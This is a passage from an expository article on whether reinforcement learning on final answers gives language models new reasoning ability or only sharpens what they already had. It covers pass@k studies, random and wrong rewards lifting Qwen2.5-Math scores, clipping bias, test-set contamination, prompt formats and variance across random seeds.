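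In four of the 20 pairs of starting and trained models, the starting model often hit the token limit used in training. On physics, these four pairs gained an average of 7.8 points from finishing more answers and 0.2 from greater reliability. The other 16 pairs gained an average of 0.2 points from finishing more answers and 3.2 from greater reliability. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets, after Yang subtracted problems that only the starting model solved.

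Many of the trained model's apparent discoveries were due to chance. Yang examined 121 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. With 56 more attempts, the starting model solved 87 of them. For another 22, the trained model was no longer the only one to succeed when Yang generated the answers again. Nine differed only in the form of the answer, and the remaining three reflected real differences in physics. The 20 models in the study were trained with different algorithms and data, so these results describe reinforcement learning on final answers in general.

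### Longer training and harder tasks

Some researchers argue that new abilities appear only after longer training. Yang tested ProRL v2, a model from a long training run, and its gain on physics came almost entirely from finishing within the token limit. This result depends on what counts as a new solution. If unsolved problems also include those where the starting model never succeeded but sometimes ran out of tokens, ProRL v2's net gain from new solutions is 6.7 points.

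Harder or less familiar tasks provide better evidence of new ability. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a controlled task whose test problems take too many elementary steps to fit within the answer length limit. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved even the hardest problems within 16 attempts, while the pretrained model almost never did in 1,024. The test had only 16 problems at each difficulty level, but the gap was very large. Training the model to imitate its own successes improved it faster at first, but the gains then levelled off.

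*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a similar result on a practical task, writing formal specifications of programs. Within 256 attempts, a 27-billion-parameter model solved 85.7% of the problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

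For search agents, *KARL* (2026) found that two attempts by the trained model beat 16 by the starting model, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the starting model could never catch up. The model's earlier training also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, but only concentrated existing ability when supervised fine-tuning came first.

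Failing any finite number of attempts does not prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average still has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. Raising a success rate from one in 100,000 to one in two technically reweights answers the model could already produce, but in practice the model has gained a skill. Sharpening therefore describes many mathematics results well, but it is not a general limit on what GRPO or reinforcement learning can do.

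### Random and wrong rewards

The most extreme evidence for sharpening comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several kinds of reward, some of which had nothing to do with being right. Accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose every time:

| Reward given for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
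| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, assigned by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

On Llama and OLMo models, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers usually had no effect or made the models worse. Anyone who tested a new reward only on Qwen could therefore mistake a useless reward for an effective one.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency, already present before training, to write Python code in its answers. It did so in 65% of them, although it could not run the code. Its answers were correct 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

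But random rewards don't favour any habit, so something else must cause the model to favour one. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* suggests that the cause is clipping. For a token with a probability of 0.9, clipping never blocks an increase, but it blocks further decreases once the probability falls below 0.72. Random updates that would otherwise cancel out can therefore make likely tokens more likely. PPO has the same bias, but neither PPO nor GRPO has it when a developer makes only one update per batch.

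Other researchers dispute this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes a study that found the clipping bias too small to explain the gains and attributed them to the strength of the starting model. The study also found improvements on some models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo 2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, and the outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt also told the model to solve a mathematics problem. Evidently the prompt can bring out useful behaviour that random updates then reinforce.

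### Contamination, prompts and seeds

Qwen's training data may also have included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems published after Qwen2.5, Qwen's rate of word-for-word completion was zero.

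Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, GRPO with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, beyond their estimate of the best the starting model could do. Random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that contamination explains the earlier results. Contamination probably explains much of them, but long arithmetic also needs different skills from competition mathematics, so the experiment does not rule out a role for the coding habit. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, Shao and colleagues found that random and other spurious rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, which fits either explanation.

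Contamination can distort pass@k as well. A base model that has memorised a solution may produce it once in 256 attempts, which looks like broad reasoning ability. Results on new problems and on other model families are therefore more informative than further tests of Qwen on MATH-500.

A badly chosen prompt can also create an apparent gain. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower on MATH-500 with the official chat format than without it, and much of the apparent improvement from training only restored the score they got without it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its starting model when the starting model is given a good prompt, which requires no training.

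Even a clean test can mislead if each method gets only one training run. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off and trained on random rewards with different random seeds, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, so a single run could have shown either result. Small tests add further uncertainty. A score of 50% on 30 problems has a standard error of about nine percentage points, and sampling more answers to the same problems does not remove it.
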